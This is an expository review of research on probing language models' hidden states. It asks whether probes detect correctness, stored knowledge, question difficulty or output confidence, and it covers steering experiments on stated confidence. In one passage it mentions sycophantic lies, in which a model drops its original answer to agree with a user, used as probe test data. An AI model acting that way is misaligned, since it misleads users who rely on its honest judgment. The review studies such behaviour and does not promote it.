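For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was right. In 9% of the questions, the model never generated the right answer, but the probe scored it above every wrong one. A random ranking would put the right answer above 50 wrong ones only 2% of the time, so chance probably doesn't explain this result. However, the researchers added the right answer, while the wrong ones came from the model. A probe that favoured any well-formed answer the model doesn't usually write would give the same result. Adding wrong answers that the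 model also never generates would test for this.

Choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe score also improved accuracy by a relative 12% over the model's default answer. Accuracy would have risen by a further 40% if the model had generated the correct answers that the probe ranked first.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, reached a similar conclusion with a probe on the exact tokens of the answer, such as the name of a city within a longer sentence. The probe detected errors better than existing methods. They also report that a model can encode the right answer while consistently generating a wrong one, as the stored-knowledge reading requires. But their probes generalized only between tasks that need similar skills, so they doubt that a universal truthfulness feature exists. Gekhman and colleagues consider the earlier work only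 a hint of hidden knowledge, because it didn't define the term or say what would demonstrate it.

The 40% gap is good evidence that hidden states contain information about answers that the output scores lack. But the gap is an average over confident and hesitant answers, so measuring how much of that information concerns confident errors requires a separate test.

### Unanimous errors on financial questions

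In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) ran such a test on questions about company filings. The model reads an excerpt with a table, picks out one to three values, and calculates a result such as a percentage change. Wang sampled eight more answers to each question and called the original answer confident if all eight matched it. On FinQA, the larger of the two question sets, 15–23% of the confident answers were wrong.

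The table shows AUROCs for these confident answers only. The combined score comes from a classifier trained on three measures of token probability and P(True), with the same labels as the probe.

| Model | Best single output score | Combined output score | Probe before the answer | Probe on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.615 | 0.646 | 0.727 | 0.766 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.550 | 0.540 | 0.699 | 0.701 |
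| Gemma-2-9B | 0.624 | 0.646 | 0.715 | 0.755 |

The answer probe had an AUROC of 0.76–0.79 over all answers, so restricting the test to confident answers lowered its AUROC only slightly, except on Llama. The combined score was also trained on labels, so training on labels doesn't explain the probe's lead.

The model can be more confident in some unanimous answers than in others. If it gives an answer 80% of the time, all eight samples will match that answer about 17% of the time. A probe could gain a little from these differences in confidence. But Wang also adjusted linearly for every confidence measure, and the probe's score still correlated with correctness at 0.23–0.38. This is strong evidence that probes track more than confidence.

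Computation errors, in which the model had the right numbers but used the wrong operation or made a slip, were 38–53% of the confident errors. The probe separated them from confident right answers with an AUROC of 0.70–0.74, compared with 0.50–0.56 for the combined output score. This result is much weaker evidence for stored knowledge, because the prompt contains the numbers that the model needs and a probe can detect a computation error without access to a stored fact.

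Most of the signal was also present before the model wrote anything. The probe at the end of the prompt reached 0.70–0.73. Since there was no answer yet, it must have used something about the question, the document or the model's preparation for the task, such as whether the question requires a calculation that the model often gets wrong. Moving the probe to the answer added about 0.04 for Qwen and Gemma, and almost nothing for Llama.

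Surface features of the text account for some of this. A probe that Wang trained on a copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights still reached 0.625 on a pilot set of 800 FinQA questions. If about 0.63 is also the right baseline for confident answers, the answer probes beat it by 0.07 to 0.14. When Wang trained probes on one question set (FinQA or TAT-QA) and tested them on the other, they lost 0.07–0.16 and usually did worse than the model's own outputs. On TAT-QA, even the probe trained on that set had an uncertain lead among confident answers, because each model made only 44–74 confident errors.

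The signal may still be useful even if it isn't a general measure of truth. If staff checked the 20% of answers with the lowest probe scores, they would catch 40% of Qwen's confident errors on FinQA. Choosing the 20% by P(True) instead would catch 23%.

### How much remains after controlling for confidence

Confidence can explain most, but not all, of a probe's success. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, found that controlling for output confidence removed 60.3% of the probe signal on average across 14 models. The remaining signal depended on each model's architecture and training. A result from one model family may therefore not hold for another, which is consistent with the large difference Gekhman and colleagues found between Gemma and Llama.

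Adding a probe to a detector that already uses the model's outputs shows how much the probe contributes beyond those outputs. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports that this raised AUROC by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model on multiple-choice questions. The gains were only 0.002 and 0.004 on a second task, where the labels depended on whether an identifier existed in a fixed knowledge base.

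On its own, however, the hidden-state detector did better on the identifier task than on multiple choice. Using the identifiers alone gave an AUROC of 0.983 for Qwen, so even a very accurate probe could add almost nothing. A probe's own AUROC can therefore be highest where the probe adds least to what a developer can learn from the outputs.

### Misconceptions and ordinary questions

The largest reported advantages for probes come from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covers 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. It uses "confidence" to mean a model's internal representation of correctness, not how strongly the model's output favours an answer.

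They paired each TruthfulQA question with right and wrong answers from the dataset and probed the last token of each answer. No question appeared in both the training and the test data. The table gives AUROCs for four of the models.

| Model | P(True) | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 Medium (355M) | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
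| Mistral-7B | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.94 |

The advantage disappeared on ordinary questions. Qwen2-7B's P(True) had an AUROC of 0.93–0.95 on science questions, common-sense questions and factual claims, and a simple classifier on the model's hidden states did about the same, at 0.91–0.97. In the same comparison, P(True) scored 0.48 on TruthfulQA and the classifier scored 0.93. Gorbett and colleagues had found the same pattern.

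Cho and colleagues attribute the difference to how misconceptions affect the output. If a model favours the popular wrong answer, every measure based on its output will favour that answer too. The hidden states may still encode that the answer is wrong, in which case only a probe will catch the error. This would support the stored-knowledge reading. The tie on ordinary questions fits both readings, because confidence and truth nearly coincide there.

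The signal has a simple structure. Comparing a hidden state's distance from the average state for right answers with its distance from the average for wrong answers scored within 0.02 of a trained probe. This method is similar to difference-of-means. On GPT-2, 25 labelled examples were enough to reach 90% of the AUROC obtained with the full dataset.

They also steered Qwen2-7B-Instruct by adding the probe's direction to every token's hidden state at layer 20, at strengths from −5 to +5. On 617 held-out TruthfulQA questions, the error rate was 56% without steering, 61% at −5 and 52% at +5. Random directions and directions perpendicular to the probe's changed the error rate by less than one percentage point. Across six models, the error rate changed by 2.8 to 10 points from one end of the range to the other.

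The controls show that the effect is specific to this direction, not just a result of disturbing the model. But even at the best setting, the model still answered more than half of the questions wrong. The researchers also learned and tested the direction on the same dataset. If the direction captured a style of wording common to correct TruthfulQA answers, adding it could improve the score by changing how the model phrases its answers.

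### Supplied answers and the model's own answers

A probe that selects well among answers supplied by a test can fail among answers written by a model, though the first task is easier to study. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) tested both tasks in *Correctness Is a Direction*. They computed a difference-of-means direction from 50 questions with supplied answers, then chose the answer that scored highest along it.

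On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, this raised accuracy by 9.7 to 32 percentage points in five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The gain on TruthfulQA was 38 to 52 points. The baseline scored each answer by the average log-probability of its tokens, given the question.

They then used the ARC direction to choose among a model's own answers. For each TriviaQA question, the model gave five answers, consisting of its default answer and sampled alternatives. Choosing the highest-scoring answer gave an accuracy of 35.3%, which is 0.7 points lower than the 36.0% for the default answer. Choosing a correct answer whenever the five included one would have given 46.7%, a gain of 10.7 points over the default.

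Armstrong and colleagues attribute the failure to the format of the answers. The ARC answers were short, while the generated answers varied in length and were sometimes full sentences, so the last token might have a quite different hidden state. This is plausible, but the source of the wrong answers also changed. People wrote the wrong answers on ARC, and the model might never have produced them, whereas the model itself generated every candidate on TriviaQA. A direction that detects answers to which the model assigns low probability, or answers that fit the question badly, could therefore succeed on ARC and fail on TriviaQA.

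Gekhman and colleagues' 12% improvement shows that a probe can help choose among a model's own answers. They trained their probe on answers the model had generated to the same kinds of questions, so the format and the source of the errors matched the test. The TriviaQA result is therefore evidence against a truthfulness direction that works everywhere, but not evidence that there is no usable signal.

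The size of the ARC gains may depend on the baseline. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 48% on ARC by answer probability, while the direction scored 80%. This baseline scores each answer's text separately, so the options never appear together in the prompt, and the score depends heavily on how common the wording is. Letting the model choose from a list can reveal knowledge that this method misses. The 32-point gain may therefore reflect a poor way of reading the output rather than knowledge missing from the output.

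### Does a TruthfulQA probe learn the style of right answers?

TruthfulQA's right answers tend to correct a popular belief. For the question of what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, right answers include that they pass through your digestive system and that nothing happens, while a wrong answer is that you grow watermelons in your stomach. Right answers often deny something or add a qualification, and wrong ones tend to make a striking claim. A classifier could learn to separate them from this difference alone, without any information about the facts.

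The smallest model in *The Confidence Manifold* gives reason to suspect that this happens. GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, is unlikely to store the correct answers to hundreds of questions designed to mislead people, yet its probe reached an AUROC of 0.80 on TruthfulQA. When Cho and colleagues applied a probe trained on GPT-2's TruthfulQA states to the three ordinary datasets, the average AUROC was 0.50, which is no better than chance.

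Larger models did little better. Across eight models, probes trained only on TruthfulQA averaged between 0.39 and 0.66 on the ordinary datasets. On HaluEval, a set of questions with passages and answers, they scored between 0.18 and 0.47, below chance. A probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99, and its direction was almost at right angles to the TruthfulQA probe's.

Tests by Armstrong and colleagues support the same conclusion. In three small models, the direction derived from ARC improved TruthfulQA accuracy by 5 to 13 points, while one derived from 50 TruthfulQA questions improved it by about 38 to 45. They interpret this as evidence that models represent factual correctness separately from "calibrated truthfulness", an answer's appropriate degree of caution. But the same pattern would also appear if TruthfulQA's right answers shared a writing style.

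Cho and colleagues tested for some surface features. A probe that used only the length of the answer had an AUROC of 0.54, and balancing the lengths barely reduced the full probe's performance. They also wrote five paraphrases of each answer, and a probe tested on unseen paraphrases reached 0.926. These results rule out length and memorised wording as explanations. But a paraphrase of "nothing happens" is still a denial, so the probe may be responding to denial or caution.

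Another shortcut is to reverse the model's confidence. TruthfulQA uses questions for which the popular answer is wrong, so a probe could do well by giving high scores to answers that the model considers unlikely. On ordinary questions, the same probe would rank right answers below wrong ones, and the Mistral-7B probe did score 0.39 there. But reversed confidence can't be the main explanation for GPT-2, because its P(True) had an AUROC of 0.44 on TruthfulQA. Reversing that gives only 0.56, far below the probe's 0.80.

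Training on several datasets removes some of these shortcuts, because a style that marks right answers in one dataset is unlikely to mark them in all. When Cho and colleagues trained probes on several datasets and tested them on a held-out one, the average AUROC rose to 0.73–0.91 for five instruction-tuned models but stayed between 0.50 and 0.56 for the three GPT-2 models. The larger models therefore seem to have a signal of correctness that isn't specific to TruthfulQA. But this signal could still be confidence, because the test sets were the ordinary ones, on which Qwen2-7B's P(True) did just as well.

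The errors collected by Simhi and colleagues avoid much of this problem, since the model writes both the right and the wrong answers and demonstrably stores the fact. In the published version of *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, a probe-based method handled confident errors better than existing methods. *HACK* reports an advantage of only 1–5% for such probes, although the researchers designed them for these errors. If a probe could easily read the stored answer, the advantage should have been larger.

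## Does the probe read the model itself or only the difficulty of the question?

Most models get hard questions wrong, so a probe that recognises hard questions can often predict a model's errors without detecting what the model knows or how confident it is. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* compares such a probe to a teacher who predicts a wrong answer whenever the problem is hard, and is often right without watching the student.

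Suppose two models each answer 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones, and each gets 90 of the easy ones and 20 of the hard ones right. A score that is high for every easy question and low for every hard one predicts which answers are correct with an AUROC of 0.85 for either model, even though it contains no information about the models themselves.

Hidden states do contain information about how difficult a question is. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained probes on 60 models to predict how hard students had found problems from a maths competition. The best probe's ranking of the problems correlated at 0.88 with the students' results. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, then compared how well probes predict human difficulty and a model's own success rate on the same problems. For two Qwen maths models, the correlation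 was 0.85–0.87 for human difficulty but only 0.64 for the model's own success, even though they estimated success from 50 attempts per problem.

The probes did, however, measure more than how difficult humans find a question. For GPT-OSS-20B, a probe trained on the model's own results predicted the model's failures better than human difficulty ratings did. But such a probe could still be measuring how difficult a question is for language models in general.

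### How much the question's text gives away

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, tested how well a classifier could predict whether LLaMA-3-8B would answer a question correctly without access to LLaMA's hidden states. The classifier saw only a vector of each question, produced by a sentence embedder, a network that turns a sentence into a vector. Its AUROC was 0.67–0.83 on six datasets, although the embedder has only 22.7 million parameters, too few to store many facts.

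They describe three shortcuts that make this possible. A model may be good at science and bad at history, so the topic predicts whether it will answer correctly. Questions with two possible answers are easier to guess than open ones. Some datasets accept too few answers. If "physics" is the only accepted field for Daniel Bernoulli, for example, a model that answers "mathematics" is marked wrong. A classifier can learn which kinds of question have this flaw.

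To reduce the shortcuts, Seo and colleagues removed two-choice questions, put different topics in the training and test data, or did both. The table gives AUROCs before and after these changes. The probe is a small neural network that takes LLaMA's hidden states as input. "One-word confidence" is calculated from the highest token probabilities at the start of the answer when the prompt asks for a single word.

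| Dataset | Embedder, before | Probe, before | Embedder, after | Probe, after | One-word confidence, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mintaka | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| HotpotQA | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| ParaRel | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Explain (long answers) | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.62 |

Before the changes, the embedder alone achieved 56–84% of the probe's margin over chance. This supports Seo and colleagues' claim that such probes' accuracy comes largely from surface patterns in the questions. But the probe still led the embedder by 0.07 to 0.18 after the changes, so the patterns they removed don't explain all of its accuracy. Some of the probe's decline may also come from testing it on new topics, which requires it to generalise further.

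On the three short-answer datasets, one-word confidence did slightly better than the probe once the shortcuts were weaker. Combining the two added 0.02 to 0.03 on HotpotQA and ParaRel but nothing on Mintaka. Much of what the probe detects beyond the question may therefore be confidence.

The size of the confound also depends on the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* compares probes with the best of several classifiers that use only features of the question. On samples of PopQA with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the probe's accuracy was 24.9 percentage points higher than the classifier's for Llama 3.2 3B, but 4.4 points higher for Qwen3-1.7B. Model size doesn't explain the difference, since the probe's lead for Qwen3-4B was 5.8 points. One cause may be that Meta trained the Llama 3 models to refuse questions they had answered confidently and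 wrongly.

These comparisons probably underestimate how well a question's difficulty can be predicted from its text. Word counts and a tiny embedder can identify the topic, but a large language model can also detect that a question concerns an obscure film or a rarely taught theorem. A stricter test is whether a model's own hidden states predict its success better than another large model's hidden states do.

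### Predicting one model's success from another's hidden states

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Generalized Correctness Models* that models have little special information about their own correctness. They fine-tuned Llama3-70B to predict, from an exam question alone, whether it would answer correctly, and its predictions were right 77.6% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama's correctness with 78.2% accuracy. But Llama3-70B answers 78.3% of these questions correctly, so always predicting success would do about as well. The similar accuracies are therefore weak evidence that the two models have equal information about Llama.

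Their stronger result is that correctness is predictable across models. They trained one 8-billion-parameter model on the past answers of eight models and compared it with eight predictors, each trained on a single model's answers. The shared predictor's AUROC was 0.041 higher on average. It read both the questions and the answers, so it could use its own knowledge to check the answers.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues directly compared probes trained on different models' hidden states. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with three sets of factual questions (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two of maths problems (MATH and GSM1K). Each model in turn was the target. They trained one probe on the target's own hidden states at the end of the question, and others on the hidden states of the other two models and of an 8-billion-parameter embedding model.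 All these probes were trained to predict whether the target had answered correctly.

On the full test sets, the target's own probe had little or no advantage over the best outside probe. For Llama and Qwen, its advantage in AUROC ranged from −0.014 to +0.002. Gemma's own probe led by about 0.02 on factual questions, but Gemma's hidden states were usually also the best outside source for predicting the other models' success. Gemma's lead may therefore come from representing the question better, which would help predict any model's success.

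### Questions on which the models disagree

Ashuach and colleagues argue that agreement between models can hide information about the target model. Two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so a probe of another model can predict the target's success by detecting whether that other model will succeed.

They then tested the probes only on questions that one model answered correctly and the other did not. In the example with 200 questions, if the two models make their errors independently within each group, exactly one is right on about 18 easy questions and 32 hard ones. Each model is right on half of the 18 and half of the 32. A score based only on difficulty therefore has an AUROC of 0.5 on these questions, down from 0.85 on the full set.

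The table shows the AUROC of the target's own probe minus that of the best outside probe. Each range covers the three target models, and a negative number means an outside probe did better.

| Dataset | Models agree on | Lead, all questions | Lead, disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mintaka | 77% | −0.005 to 0.017 | 0.016 to 0.032 |
| TriviaQA | 80% | −0.010 to 0.018 | 0.015 to 0.034 |
| HotpotQA | 83% | −0.012 to 0.021 | 0.015 to 0.025 |
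| MATH | 72% | −0.006 to 0.000 | −0.011 to −0.004 |
| GSM1K | 82% | −0.025 to −0.011 | −0.060 to 0.012 |

On factual questions, the target's own probe did better in all nine cases, each time by a statistically significant margin. In maths it had no consistent advantage. The GSM1K figures are imprecise because each pair of models disagreed on only 142 to 216 of its problems.

The paper describes the factual advantage as about 5%, which is not a difference of five percentage points. It is the share of the outside probe's distance from a perfect score that the own probe closes:

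$$\frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{own}}-\text{AUROC}_{\text{outside}}}{1-\text{AUROC}_{\text{outside}}}$$

If the outside probe scores 0.50 and the own probe 0.534, the result is 0.034/0.50, or 6.8%. On these questions, the own probes had AUROCs of only about 0.5 to 0.6, so even the better probe predicted little.

Ashuach and colleagues trained every probe on all kinds of questions and used the disagreements only for testing. On a disagreement, the target is right exactly when the other model is wrong. If the other model's hidden states perfectly showed whether it was right, a probe trained on them using only disagreements could reverse that signal and predict perfectly whether the target was right, without any information about the target.

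An outside probe trained on all questions learns that the other model's success predicts the target's success, because the models usually agree. This is false for every disagreement, so in the same extreme case the outside probe's AUROC on disagreements would be 0. Part of the own probe's lead may therefore come from this misleading signal rather than from information about the target. A probe on the embedding model is less exposed to this problem because that model doesn't answer questions, and the targets' own probes also beat it on factual questions. The own probes therefore probably use some information about the target, but the size of their lead is hard to interpret.

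The lead was near zero or slightly negative in the early layers, became reliably positive starting at about layer 10 to 15, and grew in later layers. The table averages over all the layers tested, so it understates the lead where it is greatest. In a version of the test that added the larger Qwen-3-32B as an outside source, the three original models led by 0.030 to 0.081 at the best layer. Qwen-3-32B's own probe also led on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, by 0.022 and 0.015 on average across layers, but not on Mintaka.

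### Memory or confidence?

The difference between facts and maths suggests that the probe detects something about the model's own memory. Models trained on different text store different facts, whereas the difficulty of a maths problem depends more on its structure, which any model can represent. The layers also fit this account, since Geva and colleagues found that information about a subject builds up in the early layers before attention carries it to the last token.

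Part of this signal seems to be the model's familiarity with what the question mentions. Ashuach and colleagues replaced each question with a list of its names and nouns, and trained new probes on the target model's hidden states for that list. On the factual datasets, the new probes kept 54–75% of the original probes' margin over chance. Familiarity with a name doesn't show that the model has stored the particular fact.

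Ashuach and colleagues didn't compare questions with equal output confidence, so their experiment can't show whether the model-specific part is stored knowledge or confidence. The result in maths doesn't rule out confidence either, because they read the hidden states before the model had written any reasoning, when it may not yet have favoured an answer.

Questions on which models disagree are also a poor source of the errors that best separate the two readings. If all the models have learned the same misconception, they will give the same wrong answer, and the test will exclude that question. Ashuach and colleagues also expect models to be less certain when they disagree, so confident errors may be rare among the remaining questions.

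### Plausible falsehoods and the model's own text

Difficulty is less of a problem for probes that read statements, but easy falsehoods can similarly inflate their accuracy. Azaria and Mitchell's dataset contains sentences such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion", which a model would be unlikely to write. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) reproduced Azaria and Mitchell's results and then built harder tests.

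For each true statement, such as one that places a city in a country, they substituted every other value in the dataset and computed the model's perplexity on each resulting sentence. Perplexity is low when a model assigns high probability to a text. They kept a fact only if the true version was among the 10% of candidates with the lowest perplexity, which they took as a sign that the model had stored the fact. They then chose a false version whose perplexity was at most 10% higher than the true version's, and often lower.

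Servedio and colleagues also tested sentences that the models wrote themselves. Each model answered every TriviaQA question ten times, and GPT-4o mini graded the answers. The researchers kept the questions that a model answered correctly about half the time, assuming that the model has some knowledge of those facts. The table shows the probe's average accuracy at layer 16 of Llama 2-7b, the best of the five layers tested in each case.

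| Test sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original true and false statements | 0.83 |
| Plausible falsehoods, probe trained on the original statements | 0.74 |
| Plausible falsehoods, probe trained on similar ones | 0.77 |
| The model's own answers, probe trained on similar ones | 0.59 |

The probe's accuracy fell by 6 to 9 points on plausible falsehoods. It kept most of its accuracy even though the false sentences were about as probable as the true ones, which is evidence that it used more than the probability of the text. Accuracy fell from 0.79 to between 0.58 and 0.63 on statements about animals but hardly changed on statements about cities.

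On the model's own answers, accuracy was only about 0.59, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and adjusting the cut-off didn't help. The probes for OPT-6.7b did no better, reaching at most 0.58. The model was right about half the time on every question, so a probe could gain almost nothing by recognising hard ones. That makes the result a useful check on whether probes are only reading difficulty. It agrees with the weak ranking of answers to the same question that Xi and colleagues found.

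But the fall from 0.83 to 0.59 doesn't measure the effect of difficulty alone, because the new sentences also covered many more subjects and had freer wording. The selection also removed every question that the model answered consistently, and those are the questions on which a probe could detect either firm knowledge or high confidence.

Comparing answers to the same question controls for difficulty, but the answers still differ in their text. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, a probe on the first 48 tokens of reasoning scored the eventually correct attempt higher in 74% of pairs of attempts at the same logic question. A separate language model, fine-tuned to make the same prediction from the visible text alone, did about as well. The probe may therefore not have needed any information beyond what the model had already written.

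## Are truth, confidence and stated confidence separate directions?

If truth, confidence and stated confidence lie along different directions in a model's hidden states, developers could read or change each one separately. Researchers have tested this by fitting a direction for each property and measuring the angles between them. Many of these angles are close to 90 degrees, but random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually nearly perpendicular too, so the angles alone are weak evidence that the properties are separate.

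### What the angle between two directions can show

The usual measure is cosine similarity. For directions *a* and *b*, it is

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

It equals 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 if they are opposite.

A cosine near zero shows only that two directions are no more alike than random ones, because two random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost always close to orthogonal. A random vector of length 1 in *d* dimensions has squared coordinates that add up to 1, so each averages 1/*d*, and a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/√*d*. If we rotate the axes so that a second direction lies along the first axis, the cosine between the two is the random vector's first coordinate. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 4,096 dimensions, a typical cosine between random directions is about 1/64,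 or 0.016.

Fitting errors also push cosines toward zero. Suppose two probes' weight vectors are each the sum of the same correct direction, of length 1, and a random error of length 3. The errors are nearly orthogonal to each other and to the correct direction, so the cosine between the probes is about 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. Both probes could still be accurate if the hidden states vary little along the errors.

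The cosine also depends on how researchers find the directions. In a simplified example, hidden states contain only two numbers, one for the model's success rate on a question and one for the confidence it will state. The two numbers have the same spread and correlate at 0.5 across questions.

| Method | Direction for success | Direction for stated confidence | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
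| Difference of averages | (1, 0.5) | (0.5, 1) | 0.8 |

Regression gives orthogonal directions because each quantity can be predicted from its own number alone. The difference of averages gives similar directions because questions with a high success rate also tend to have high stated confidence. Both results are correct, but the similarity between the directions doesn't equal the 0.5 correlation between success rate and stated confidence in either case.

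Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, use a version of the cosine that solves this problem for probes:

$$\cos_\Sigma(a,b)=\frac{a^\top\Sigma\, b}{\sqrt{a^\top\Sigma\, a}\,\sqrt{b^\top\Sigma\, b}}$$

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, so the result is the correlation between the two probes' scores on those data. When Ying and colleagues trained probes on one dataset and tested them on another, this measure explained 98% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Their hidden states had 8,192 dimensions, but most of the variation lay in fewer than 100. The ordinary cosine weights all dimensions equally, including the thousands that barely affect a probe's scores.

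### Success rate and stated confidence

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar compared a direction for a model's success rate with one for its stated confidence. They studied Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In one prompt they asked the model only for an answer, and in another only for a rating, from 0 to 100, of its confidence that it could answer correctly. They fitted probes to the hidden state at the end of each prompt using ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large weights.

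In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the success probe's score correlated at 0.80 with the share of correct answers among 50 samples. On test data, the success probe explained up to 55% of the variance in its target, and the stated-confidence probe explained up to 85%. The cosine similarity between the two probes' weights stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has well-calibrated information about its accuracy but doesn't use it when stating its confidence.

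The success probe reads the hidden state before the model starts to answer, so it could be tracking question difficulty. The low cosine is also close to what two random directions would give. Miao and Ungar got better evidence of separation by finding ten directions for each quantity and removing them from the hidden states. When they removed the ten for success, a probe for stated confidence kept 96–99% of its explained variance. When they removed the ten for stated confidence, a probe for success kept 72–96%. Most of the information about each quantity therefore remains after the other's directions are removed. But the two sets weren't fully independent, since the best-matched combinations of directions from each correlated at 0.23 to 0.36 in most layers.

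Directions computed as a difference of averages gave quite different cosines. With the confidence-only prompt, the cosine between the success and stated-confidence directions reached +0.26. With a prompt that asked the model to rate its confidence and also solve the problem, it fell to −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this the "reasoning contamination effect", because they think solving a problem disrupts the model's assessment of its confidence. However, they say they took all hidden states from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. So the written reasoning can't have caused the reversal, although the request to solve the problem may have.

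They also tested whether the stated-confidence direction affects what the model says. To build a steering vector, they had the model rate its confidence on the same questions with different notes attached, such as one telling it to assume it was probably wrong. For each question, they subtracted the average hidden state for ratings below 25% from the average for ratings above 75%, then averaged the differences over all questions. Adding this vector while Llama-3.1-8B rated its confidence on TriviaQA raised the average rating from 48% to 88%, and subtracting it lowered the rating to 18%. The effect was smaller for Qwen2.5-7B, whose ratings ranged from 46% to 68%. A vector built from maths problems also changed ratings on other datasets.

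This vector comes from comparing each question only with itself, so it leaves out most of what makes the model more likely to succeed on one question than on another. This method therefore makes the vector more likely to be only weakly related to success.

In the main steering experiments, the model answered and rated its confidence in separate runs, so steering the ratings couldn't affect its answers. When the model answered and rated its confidence in one response, accuracy fell more as steering changed the stated confidence more. Accuracy and stated confidence can therefore interact even if their directions are nearly orthogonal.

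Miao and Ungar then used the success probe to choose a steering strength for each question, so that the model's stated confidence would match the probe's estimate. On maths problems, the calibration error fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama and from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral. This shows that steering can make a model state a given confidence. Showing users the probe's estimate directly might work just as well, but Miao and Ungar didn't compare the two.

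### Many directions for the same property

Other studies have found different directions for the same property on different datasets. Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025), in *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, trained probes on 16 datasets to predict from a question whether the model would answer correctly. In Llama-3.1-8B, nearly all the resulting directions were close to orthogonal, and most probes did little better than chance on other datasets. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, probes trained on any one of three sets of maths word problems worked on the other two. Probes also transferred better between datasets in instruction-tuned models. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) also reports near-orthogonal directions for different tasks.

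Cohen and colleagues conclude that models have several types of uncertainty. But they trained the probes on correctness, and hard questions may look different in each dataset. One probe could learn that long questions are hard, and another that obscure names are hard, which would give different directions even if the model had only one kind of uncertainty. Fitting errors may also make the directions differ, because the Llama probes were only 58–76% accurate on their own datasets. Training two probes on separate halves of one dataset would show how low the cosine can be when the underlying direction is the same.

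Poor transfer doesn't rule out a shared direction either. Ying and colleagues collected true and false statements about definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics, along with sycophantic lies, in which a model abandoned its original answer to agree with a user. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, probes trained on any one kind of statement worked on the other four but had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies. A probe trained on all the data did well on everything, so a general direction existed even though training on one kind of statement hadn't produced it.

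They then looked for more directions using concept erasure, which removes information about a property from hidden states. They trained a probe on all the data, removed its direction, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated this. The first five directions were orthogonal to one another, yet each separated true from false on every kind of data. After they also removed directions that only some kinds of data shared, new probes were accurate on the kind they were trained on and close to chance on the others.

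In another erasure test, Ying and colleagues removed all linear information about one kind of truth. Probes for the other kinds stayed accurate on their own data but no longer transferred to some of the rest. They conclude that models have truth directions of every degree of generality, from ones that work everywhere to ones that work for a single kind of statement.

Orthogonality can't establish that two probes detect different properties, since the five general directions are orthogonal but were all trained on the same labels. Similarly, in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), steering vectors from two families of methods had cosines of at most 0.04 but comparable effects on behaviour.

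These experiments didn't fit a direction for confidence, so some of the truth directions could be tracking it. A steering test gives some reason to suspect this. Ying and colleagues measured how strongly Llama-3.1-8B favoured the right answer over a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. Steering along the directions for single kinds of truth slightly strengthened this preference on average, while steering along the general direction weakened it. The gains came mostly on questions where the model already favoured the right answer, with almost no effect where it favoured the wrong one. We'd expect this if the directions made the model more confident in answers it already favoured.

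### Stated confidence and the decision to answer

Stated confidence might track whether a model will stand by its answer more than whether the answer is right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested this by having a model answer a question and state its confidence. The model later received its answer again and either gave it to a user or said "I don't know".

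In four models without step-by-step reasoning, stated confidence predicted the later decision whether to answer better than it predicted correctness, with a median AUROC gap of 0.13. For the probability of the chosen option, the median gap was only 0.02. The larger gap could arise even if stated confidence were only an estimate of correctness, as long as the model withheld answers whenever that estimate was low. To rule this out, Kumaran subtracted the part of stated confidence that the option probability could predict. The remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49).

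The hidden states showed a similar split. Kumaran trained two probes on Gemma 4 31B's hidden state just after its answer, before the second stage. One predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, and the other predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66. The cosine between their weight vectors was −0.01. The AUROC gap is better evidence than the cosine that the decision and correctness are distinct, because the weights of such a weak correctness probe may be mostly noise.

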